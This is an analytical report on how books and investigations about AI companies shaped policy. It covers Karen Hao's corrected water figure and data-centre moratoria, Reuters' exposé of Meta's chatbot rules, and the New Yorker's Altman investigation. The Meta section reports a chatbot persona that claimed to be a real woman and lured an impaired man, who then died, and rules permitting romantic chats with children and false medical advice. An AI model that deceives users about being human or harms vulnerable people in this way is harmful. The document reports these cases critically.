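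Reviewers mostly liked the book. John Thornhill of the Financial Times called it the most insightful portrait of Hassabis so far, in a line quoted on the publisher's page, and Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) found it "charming". A LessWrong user, in *Book review*, thought it a very good history of DeepMind but could not tell whether one sentence expressed Mallaby's view or Hassabis's. The sentence blamed the race with China for making it almost impossible to restrain the race among American companies. Such ambiguity is a more worrying effect of a writer's closeness to his subject than open praise, because readers can discount praise. It also matters for policy, since the claim gives American companies an excuse not to slow down. The reviewer thought Mallaby's own evidence suggested instead that Altman and Musk started a race for reasons unrelated to China.

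At the launch, Mallaby said that Hassabis genuinely cares about safety. To show that he had not simply accepted Hassabis's account of himself, he told a story about a friend, a publisher with no technical training, who met Hassabis at a children's birthday party and advised him to make two AI systems compete with each other. Hassabis, the world expert on such systems, said it was a very good idea. The story is good evidence that Hassabis is polite, but it reveals little about what he would do if safety cost Google money. Mallaby also addressed the harder question of how to judge a man who calls AI dangerous and keeps making it more powerful. He said one could call that hypocrisy, or accept that nothing would improve if Hassabis left to do theoretical physics.

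Mallaby has also added to the dispute over the origins of the Bletchley Park summit. In his version, Hassabis suggested to Sunak in 2023 that Britain host a conference on AI safety and invite China. Sunak and TIME's sources both said the idea began inside the government, though they disagreed about when. Each account credits the people most likely to have been its source.

### Lawyers, campaigners and officials

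The easily documented uses of these books don't show that they influenced policy. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) covered the OpenAI Files, a critical report on the company's governance and leadership, and cited Hao's Atlantic article in describing executives' doubts about Altman. Within a month of publication, her reporting had become part of the standard case against him, at least among critics and business journalists.

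The books had less to add in the courts. Musk had sued OpenAI before they came out, and his lawyers could demand emails and question witnesses under oath, so they did not need a reporter's account of what Murati had told the board. Toner had also given her reasons for the firing a year before the books were published. Even if an official acted on the board's complaints, it would be hard to show that Hagey or Hao was the source.

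Mallaby is closer to people who make policy. A State Department officer attended his book launch, and Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the book "required reading" in the council's *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. At the launch, Mallaby argued that governments should enforce safety standards on every laboratory and negotiate an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also wanted to ban open-weight models, and proposed to win China's agreement by letting it buy more semiconductors. If Washington adopts any of these proposals, Mallaby's position at the think tank may have helped as much as his 35 hours with Hassabis.

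## A wrong water figure and the politics of data centres

Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that the data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. Readers could check this claim with simple arithmetic, and it was wrong. The data centre would have used, at most, roughly as much water as the residents. Hao corrected the sentence in December 2025, while campaigns against data centres were spreading across the United States. There is little sign that the wrong figure helped to bring about bans on construction, although campaigners often complain about water.

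### Litres and cubic metres

Google told Chile's environmental agency that it planned for the data centre to use 169 litres of drinking water a second, which comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year. MOSACAT, a local water group, found the 169-litre figure in the company's 347-page filing. For the town, Hao used a figure for household water use in 2019, which the municipal water agency had given in reply to a freedom of information request. She took it to be 5,097,946 litres. Dividing the data centre's planned annual use by that number gives 1,045.

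Hao (2025) explained in a correction on her website that the agency's figure was in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres, but the document had given the wrong unit. Her figure for the town's water use was therefore a thousand times too small, though she was right about the data centre. The residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres, so the data centre could use 1.045 times as much as they did. Her new sentence says only that the data centre could use more water than the whole population.

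Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, found the error. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, argued that even a ratio of one was too high and put it at about 0.22. A water permit has to cover the worst case, with every server running on the hottest days. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw the same maximum and used about a fifth of it. Masley therefore assumed that Cerrillos would need about a million gallons a day instead of four million. That is roughly 3 per cent of what the local system supplies to 650,000 people, or enough for 19,500 of them, and 19,500 is 0.22 of 88,000. (He made a slip of his own on the way, turning 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion a year instead of 1.387 billion. The answer still rounds to 3 per cent, but nobody should put much weight on the second digit of 0.22.)

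The gap between 1.045 and 0.22 depends almost entirely on whether one counts the water Google could have drawn or the water it would probably have drawn. Hao defended using the maximum on the grounds that the data centre had not been built and scientists do not agree on what discount to apply. Companies can also ask for more later, as Amazon did in Aragon, Spain, where it sought 48 per cent more water for three existing data centres. Her "could use" is literally accurate, but she compares the data centre's maximum with the town's actual consumption, and many readers will take the figure as a forecast. Masley's estimate is a better guess at normal use, though it relies on one site in another country.

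Hao corrected a second passage at the same time. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. The researchers had estimated withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, including water that power stations use for cooling and then return. They put consumption, the water that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates, at about a tenth of that.

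### How the error got past four fact-checkers

Hao had doubted the Cerrillos figure before publication. She and Masley discussed in the comments under his post how it ended up in the book anyway. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the water agency whether it meant cubic metres, but the agency never replied. They then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the number. Hao also had four fact-checkers, whom she thanks by name in the book.

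She asked the right question but accepted a weak answer. People who have followed the same story may all have taken the number from the same source, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. Simple division would have been a better check. If 88,000 people use 5,097,946 litres in a year, each uses 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass. The average Chilean buys about 180 litres a day. One of Masley's readers noticed another clue in the same chapter, where Hao wrote that a planned Google data centre in Uruguay would use two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people. The maximum for Cerrillos was about twice that, so it should have matched the use of around 100,000 people. Hao's sentence implied the use of 88 million people, more than four times the population of Chile.

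Checking the sentence against its source would not have caught the error, because the number and the word "liters" both appeared on the same page of the document. As Masley pointed out, the agency's table had no units. In the translation Hao gave him, "liters" appears only in the original request, which the agency had copied above its answer. Hao took full responsibility and accepted that a sense-check would have caught the mistake.

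The book had been out for about six months and had nearly 1,000 reviews on Amazon when Masley wrote about the error. Hao replied to him by 17 November and published her correction on 17 December. Masley commended her the next day for being "super direct". A month is reasonably fast for a book, since she had to get an answer from a Chilean agency and send new wording to her publisher, but copies already sold still contain the old sentence. She had also printed the whole calculation in her endnotes, which made the mistake much easier for a stranger to find.

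### Repeating the claim and the correction

Before the correction, Hao repeated the thousandfold claim in a Tech Policy Press interview, which Masley quoted. Other outlets mostly repeated the concern about water without the number. When Democracy Now! interviewed her in June 2025, its presenter read out a passage that lists water among the resources AI companies seize. In January 2026, after the correction, The Intercept (2026) still introduced the book as an account of harms including AI's "extreme water usage".

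By then other writers were citing the error in wider arguments about data centres. Engineering Ethics Blog (2026) mentioned it in April while complaining about protest signs in San Marcos, Texas, that showed a tap with a single drop of water. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* called it perhaps the "highest-profile debunked case" and said the book had helped to make people worry about water. In July the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, released a podcast, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), and promised to explain why a bestselling book had overestimated "AI's water use by one thousand times". This exaggerated Hao's mistake, which concerned one town and one data centre that Google never built, not AI's water use as a whole.

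### Small national totals and local shortages

Masley sees the error as part of a wider problem. He thinks hardly anyone covering AI and water looks at the numbers, and that reporters quote millions of gallons without saying what other industries use. He has some good evidence. According to his figures, which Willison quoted in *The AI water issue is fake*, all American data centres together used about 0.2 per cent of the country's fresh water in 2023, and most of them were serving the ordinary internet. In Maricopa County, a desert area of Arizona with many new data centres, they account for 0.12 per cent of water use, compared with 3.8 per cent for golf courses. Masley also said on Carnegie's podcast that the researcher behind the famous estimate of a bottle of water per chatbot prompt no longer believes it and thinks current models use about 30 times less. Campaigners were still circulating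 a similar figure in March 2026.

Masley is not a neutral party, though he says industry does not pay him. He disclosed that an Anthropic employee sits on his organisation's board. WIRED reported that the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, had shared one of his posts, and that its co-chairs had dismissed data centres' water use as less than that of America's golf courses. None of this affects his arithmetic, which Hao accepted.

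The other reading is that data centres can strain a town's water supply even if their national total is small, because the town cannot easily draw on a reservoir 1,000 miles away. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water was not a nationwide crisis but that AI data centres would be "a big problem" in places already short of it. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computing's use of energy and water, thinks people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computers, but he also said that each project needs its own assessment. In Cerrillos, for example, even the corrected figure meant that Google was seeking permission to take as much drinking water as all the town's homes used, during a drought that had already lasted nine years.

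Companies and officials have also made data centres' water use hard to report accurately. The Dalles, a city in Oregon, fought The Oregonian for months in 2022 to keep a Google data centre's water use secret, and Google began publishing such figures only after the lawsuit. Masley's comparison with The Dalles was possible partly because the newspaper insisted on seeing the figures. In Uruguay, the environment ministry withheld Google's figures until a researcher sued. Eric Masanet, who has studied data centres for two decades, told a congressional subcommittee that the United States lacks the data to answer basic questions about their power and water use, according to the Bren School at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he teaches.

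Masley's criticism therefore discredits the common habit of quoting large numbers without a comparison, but not reporting on particular places. His claim is narrower than his headlines suggest. He has found no American case in which the *normal operation* of a data centre harmed access to water, but that excludes construction, which residents of Newton County, Georgia, blamed when their taps ran dry.

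### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York made the most prominent American proposal to stop data centres. Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on 16 December 2025, the day before Hao published her correction. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reported that he was worried about jobs and children's development. His February statement welcoming a moratorium in Denver, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, did mention water, but only in half a sentence, alongside land and electricity costs. It then turned to mass unemployment and the danger that AI would escape human control.

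Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, on 25 March 2026. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release, ensured that workers shared in the gains, and prevented new data centres from raising people's bills or harming the environment. The bill begins with several pages of findings, nearly all of them warnings from technology executives and scientists. They include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

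The findings do not mention Hao or any other journalist. One finding describes what Jeff Bezos has "reportedly" told Amazon's staff, so someone in Sanders's office had presumably read a news story, but the text does not identify it. Water comes up much later, alongside wastewater, noise and cooling chemicals, in a list of things the Secretary of Energy would have to report every quarter.

The sponsors did not campaign on water either. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez complained about surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills in the announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and neither of them mentioned water. At the launch, Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Ocasio-Cortez's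 House office announced the companion bill on 24 June, with nine co-sponsors, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Water again appeared only as a subject for reporting.

Ocasio-Cortez is concerned about data centres' effect on water, and in May she held up a jar of contaminated water at a House hearing (Reed, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez Corners EPA Administrator on Water Quality Near Data Centers*). She had met families in Morgan County, Georgia, who blamed a Meta data centre for spoiling their wells, so she did not need a book about Chile to raise the issue.

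The bill has little chance of passing. According to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026), most members of both parties rejected a moratorium, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman said he would not help hand China the lead in AI.

### Electricity bills, neighbours and other reporters

Local opposition to data centres began before Hao's book came out. By March 2025, two months before publication, it had delayed or blocked about $64 billion of American projects, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Residents of Cerrillos had also obstructed a Google project, which the company halted in 2024 after a court told it to reconsider how climate change would affect the aquifer.

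*The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, repeats the $64 billion figure and describes several early campaigns. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, became the first American city to impose a one-year moratorium on data centres, after more than 5,500 residents opposed a project whose intended user was kept secret. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Food & Water Watch began calling for a national moratorium that October and was "out of hand dismissed" until other groups and Sanders joined in.

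This report's section on water cites Bloomberg, The New York Times, The Oregonian, El País and the government's Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, among others, but not Hao's book. It would probably have cited the book if campaigners had taken their case on water from it. Bloomberg had found that about two-thirds of American data centres built since 2022 were in places short of water. The journalism that contributed to the campaign was mostly newspaper and news agency reporting about places where American voters live.

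Electricity prices probably mattered more than any of it. Average household rates rose 31 per cent between 2020 and 2025, after rising 4 per cent in the previous five years. Data centres are only one reason for the increase, but people see it on their monthly bills, whereas they depend on reporters to learn about an aquifer. In Daly's account, the backlash was about power prices first, then pollution and water, and power prices had already helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025.

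The timing also counts against the wrong figure as a cause of the moratoria. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria by March 2026, and the number roughly tripled by October, long after Hao had withdrawn her claim. *Empire of AI* may still have made some activists readier to see a data centre as an intrusion. Masley says that people who disagree with him about water often tell him to read it. But no official seems to have cited the book as a reason for a moratorium.

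### Moratoria at the end of 2026

New York imposed the first statewide data-centre moratorium on 14 July 2026. King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul cited rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources, and that the legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium the month before. Hochul's order stops environmental permits for data centres that need at least 50 megawatts while officials study their effects, including on water. Legislators in 14 states had introduced restrictions by then, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

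Cities and counties have gone further. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that most states had at least one local pause on data centres by August. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) reports that local governments in California passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October.

These measures have so far stopped very little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis went through more than 300 local moratoria project by project, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gave its results in October. Data centres planned in the affected areas would draw about 21 gigawatts, but only three projects, with 2.3 gigawatts between them, were likely to be late. Most moratoria covered the wrong site or came after the developer had its permit. The firm expected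 38 gigawatts of new capacity nationally in 2027. (It left out a pause by Texas's environmental regulator.)

In the November elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC, and Bloomberg found only one town that sided with the developers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quoted both. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) listed voters' concerns as energy bills, land use and local control. In Ohio, ten cities and villages changed their charters to keep out the largest data centres, some with over 70 per cent of the vote (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). Georgia and Maine also elected governors who want statewide pauses. A state can refuse permits that a county cannot, so those two governors could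 delay more construction than hundreds of local votes have.

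## Reuters' reporting on Meta's chatbot rules for children

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation the next morning. By mid-September, the attorneys general of 44 states and territories had written to the leading AI companies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children, and bereaved parents had testified in the Senate. Several of the officials who pursued Meta cited Horwitz by name, whereas officials who wanted to stop data centres rarely cited a journalist.

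### What the rules allowed

Horwitz had seen a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also permitted false medical advice, such as recommending healing crystals for advanced colon cancer. The text of the story is on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, about the two reporters' 2026 prize for their work on Meta.

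Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was authentic. He called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. But according to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations with children inconsistently. The company would not release the revised rules, and it still let chatbots give false information and flirt with adults.

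The reporting's clearest effect came before publication, when a reporter's questions led Meta to delete the worst passages without pressure from readers or the government.

A companion story the same day described an adult victim, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey who had struggled to concentrate since a stroke. On Facebook Messenger he exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. The chatbot assured him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train there, and he died of his injuries three days later. Horwitz found nothing in the rules to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or proposing to meet.

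The rules showed what Meta permitted but not how often its chatbots did it. Horwitz had already reported in The Wall Street Journal on 26 April that, in tests, Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with users who identified themselves as children. A month later, attorneys general from 28 states asked Meta whether it had removed safeguards to allow this. Their letter, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), cites Horwitz's article in 22 of its 26 footnotes.

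### Letters to Meta

Hawley (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 15 August. His letter began "Reports indicate that Meta approved internal rules" and did not name Reuters. But he demanded, by 19 September, every draft and final version of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a title the public knew only from Horwitz's reporting. He also asked who had decided to change the rules, and when. In the press release *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), his staff attributed the demand to "new disturbing reporting". The title and the staff's wording are strong evidence that Horwitz's reporting prompted the demand, although neither document names him.

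Four days later Brian Schatz, the Democrat who had cited Kelsey Piper's reporting to OpenAI the year before, led a letter to Meta. Hawley and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, also signed it (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). A footnote in the letter cites Horwitz's story about Wongbandue (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2025).

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also cited Horwitz. In a letter published by his office, he wrote that Meta had not revised the rules "until the Reuters report made them public". He was slightly wrong about the timing, since Meta revised them after Horwitz asked about them, before the report came out. Markey had already complained to Zuckerberg about chatbots in a September 2023 letter, and the report gave him new evidence.

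The attorneys general wrote to Meta and most of its main competitors on 25 August. Their letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), quotes the Meta rules in its third paragraph and names "Reuters' investigation" in its first footnote. The attorneys general promised to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children and warned the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The letter imposed no new duties. They also mentioned their earlier complaint to Meta and two families' lawsuits, so the Reuters story prompted the letter but was not the only reason for it.

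### The FTC's study

On 11 September the FTC announced that it had ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots, made money from users' attention and limited harm to children. The companies had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The commission used its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

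The FTC's announcement mentions no journalism, but two of the three commissioners who voted for the study explained their reasons separately. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who had killed himself in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and cites a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and the family's lawsuit. It then discusses Meta's rules, citing Horwitz's Reuters story.

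Melissa Holyoak also cited Horwitz, but for his April article in the Journal. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) wrote that troubling reports had led her to encourage a study, and she listed her speeches of 22 April and 4 June as examples. The first speech came four days before the Journal article, and the other report she cited appeared in May. She may have been thinking of earlier coverage, but neither article can have started her campaign for a study. The Reuters story came later still, though it may have led the commission to act sooner or helped persuade her colleagues.

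The story about Wongbandue had a more distinct effect on the debate about the study. In February 2026 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate's committee on ageing asked the FTC to look at older and disabled people as well (Scott and Gillibrand 2026). They retold his story, cited Horwitz, and pointed out that the orders treated everyone aged 25 or over as a single group. The letter was only a request, but his story probably prompted it, since nearly all the other official letters were about children.

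### The parents' testimony

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 16 September. Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’*, called it Congress's first major hearing on chatbot safety and linked it to "a spate of recent reporting". Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025) reported that Hawley had called the hearing after reports of young people's suicides.

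The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), supports Axios. In his opening statement Hawley talked about the families, the profit motive and two Meta whistleblowers who had testified the week before, but not the leaked rules. None of the three parents who testified was there to talk about Meta. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, was suing OpenAI. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide, was suing Character Technologies and Google, as was a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe. (Another witness, Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, did describe dangerous replies that Meta's chatbot had given to test accounts posing as teenagers.)

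Two days later, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In his new letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) attributed the expansion to "recent testimony", which came from parents and other witnesses. By his own account, a news report had prompted the original inquiry.

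Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI said it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies all told NPR that they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer (*Their teenage sons died by suicide*, 2025). With lawsuits, a hearing and an FTC study all under way, nobody can say how much Horwitz's reporting contributed to these decisions.

### Lawsuits, The New York Times and older campaigns

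The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August, and Hill's article about their son went online the same day. By then, Hawley had opened his inquiry, and the senators and attorneys general had sent their letters, so the Raine case cannot explain any of those actions. But it probably explains more of the hearing than the Meta rules do.

Garcia and Doe had sued in the autumn of 2024, and the Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote about Sewell Setzer's death that October. It is hard to separate the newspaper's influence from the families'. Reporters can draw on the documents in a lawsuit, and their coverage brings the case to a wider audience, which can include other victims. Doe told the senators that learning about Garcia had given her the courage to bring her own case. She did not say how she had learned about Garcia, but news coverage is the most likely source. The families would presumably have sued without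 the Times's coverage, but fewer senators might have noticed their cases.

Child-safety campaigners had also been working for years. At the hearing Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that the Senate had passed his Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 but that technology companies had blocked it in the House. Fifty-four attorneys general had asked Congress in 2023 to study how people use AI to create images of child sexual abuse. Horwitz's story therefore reached officials who already distrusted Meta and had signed similar letters before.

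### The GUARD Act and SB 243

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to check users' ages and chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee planned to debate and vote on it on 30 April 2026, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). The Raines, Garcia and another parent, Mandi Furniss, planned to attend, and wrote beforehand to the leaders of two Senate committees, "For us, this issue is not abstract." By then Schatz had joined Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, in proposing a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, so two of the senators who had signed the same letter to Meta in August were backing different bills.

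The GUARD Act came after the Reuters story, and its lead sponsor had opened his inquiry because of that story, so the story plausibly influenced the bill. The letters are stronger evidence of the story's influence, because the bill covers companion chatbots in general, which were the subject of the parents' lawsuits. A rule against Meta's romantic role-play could have been much narrower.

California's SB 243 had already passed the state Senate when Reuters reported on Meta's rules in August 2025, so the reporting did not prompt the bill, though the events of that month may have made the last votes easier. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it in June. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must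 remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

New York and Maine acted before California did. Horwitz noted in August that both states already required chatbots to disclose that they were not human, so state legislation was well under way when his reporting appeared.

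### Why officials could act so quickly

Horwitz had covered much the same danger in the Journal in April, and the responses to the two stories suggest what a leaked document adds. A month after the Journal article, 28 attorneys general wrote to Meta, all from offices held by Republicans. Only 11 days after the Reuters story, 44 signed a letter, including Democrats from California, Illinois and New York. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, who signed both letters, explained why the rules were worse than bad behaviour by a chatbot. An algorithm that goes astray "can be fixed", he said, but people running a company had adopted guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". A company can more easily dismiss an alarming test result as a malfunction than a policy its lawyers approved.

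The comparison is imperfect because the August letter also followed the April story, the May letter and several more months of public worry. But the document probably helped officials move fast, because they could quote it the same day without first establishing what had happened.

Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said that "real people" telling the committee about their tragedies had brought a distant issue close to home, and that child safety was one of the few subjects that united its most conservative and most liberal members. That unity made it easy to find signatures for a letter within days, but it had not been enough to get Blumenthal's bill through the House in three years.

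Officials could also act immediately under existing law. The FTC could order a study, a subcommittee chairman could demand records, and attorneys general could threaten to enforce laws, including criminal laws, that they thought Meta's chatbots might be breaking. Later in 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta under existing law, citing Horwitz's reporting on fraudulent advertisements. Employees who wanted to report dangerous AI, by contrast, had needed Congress to pass a new whistleblower law.

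It is less clear how well existing law fits chatbots. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Horwitz that a platform producing troubling material differs from one that lets users post it, but that "legally we don't have the answers yet". Blumenthal said companies were arguing that product liability law does not apply to chatbots because chatbots are services. Garcia said the makers of Character.AI had claimed First Amendment protection, so far without success. Doe's case had not reached a public trial. She testified that the company had forced her into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which limited the company's liability to $100.

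## The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman

On 6 April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation into whether Sam Altman could be trusted to run OpenAI. The reporters were Ronan Farrow, who had helped expose the film producer Harvey Weinstein, and Andrew Marantz, a staff writer at the magazine. They spent 18 months on the article, which ran to about 16,000 words, and talked to more than 100 people, including Altman about a dozen times. It was much harder to quote than Jeff Horwitz's story about Meta eight months earlier, which gave officials a sentence about children that they could quote the next day.

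The article drew a lot of attention, but it does not seem to have changed any policy. Two letters that members of Congress sent to Altman in the following months relied on other journalism. OpenAI made the most direct use of the article in an official matter when it asked two state attorneys general to investigate Elon Musk.

### New documents in a familiar story

Keach Hagey and Karen Hao had already explained why OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023. Farrow and Marantz added the documents behind that decision, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. The reporters called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase that Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted. People in Silicon Valley had passed Sutskever's memos around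 for years but rarely discussed them openly.

In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz told David Remnick, the magazine's editor, that the memos contained only a pattern of behaviour, with no smoking gun. If there had been one, he said, people would have known about it long before.

The most useful new finding concerned the outside inquiry into Altman's removal, which the directors who fired him had demanded as a condition of leaving the board. OpenAI hired WilmerHale, a law firm whose published reports on the Enron and WorldCom scandals ran to hundreds of pages, but the firm gave its findings on OpenAI only orally. OpenAI released only an 800-word press release that blamed a breakdown in trust, so outsiders could not check what the lawyers had found.

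Farrow and Marantz also reported that a director had apparently wanted to vote against turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. A lawyer at the meeting warned that a dissenting vote could attract too much scrutiny, and the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account.

By Farrow's account, OpenAI's leaders in its early years considered offering AGI to the highest international bidder and playing China, Russia and the United States off against each other. Some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI said this was one of many ideas it had considered, and it never carried out the plan. Marantz recalled another defence, that the leaders had discussed giving the technology away, not selling it.

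When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he complained about a lack of computing power but did not give a figure. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the superalignment team, which he helped to lead. *The New Yorker* reported that the team received between 1 and 2 per cent, on ageing hardware, according to jeanne-s's summary of the article in *OpenAI policy plan*.

### Regulation in public and in private

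The reporters also described how Altman's position on regulation had changed. Officials who worked on national security under President Biden told them that Altman used to visit the White House often and ask for stricter rules. He said Biden's executive order on AI did not go far enough. After Donald Trump took office, Altman embraced the new administration's push to build faster.

*OpenAI made economic proposals* (Nguyen, 2026), a column for The Verge, summarized the investigation's account of how Altman and OpenAI responded to AI regulation. Altman proposed a federal agency for advanced AI in 2023, but he worked privately against laws that contained his own safety proposals. A legislative aide in California accused OpenAI of "increasingly cunning, deceptive behavior" in trying to kill a state bill. In 2025 the company subpoenaed supporters of another California bill, one of whom told The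 New Yorker that the aim was to "basically scare them into shutting up". OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was directing or funding its critics.

Much of this was public before the article appeared. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a non-profit that campaigns for AI laws, had complained about his own subpoena, and reporters had covered OpenAI's lobbying against California's SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act. The new material was testimony from officials who had heard Altman ask for more regulation.

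A company can want one national law and oppose a state law without contradicting itself, and many companies say this is their position. It is harder to explain why Altman, who thought Biden's order was too weak, was content to see it go. Nguyen wrote that Altman had persuaded Trump to end the safety initiatives, but this probably overstates Altman's influence, since the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its 2024 platform. Altman says he has adapted to changing circumstances, an explanation Farrow thought was not totally unfair. Marantz was less forgiving, pointing out that Altman had recruited people by telling them that AI might kill everyone, and now describes the alignment problem as something closer to an annoying Instagram feed.

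### Interviews with Altman and papers he did not control

Remnick had interviewed Altman in 2023 and found it "like interviewing a cloud". Farrow and Marantz had an advantage over him because they could compare what Altman told them with documents and with what other people remembered.

The reporters asked Altman, for example, whether anyone had heard WilmerHale's findings apart from the two directors who oversaw the inquiry. He said he believed that everyone who joined the board later had been told. A person with direct knowledge said this was a lie. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. He said the answer mattered because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and under Delaware law its shareholders could then demand the underlying records.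 The reporters had an answer to check because they had access to Altman, but a reporter who relied on him would probably have printed it unchecked.

Altman also told the reporters, in remarks not found in any memo, that he disliked conflict and wanted to please people, and that this had caused problems, especially earlier in his career. He admitted that his "vibes" did not match traditional thinking about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. (The Decoder is a technology news site unrelated to the podcast.) *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), on the blog Daring Fireball, gave him credit for cooperating.

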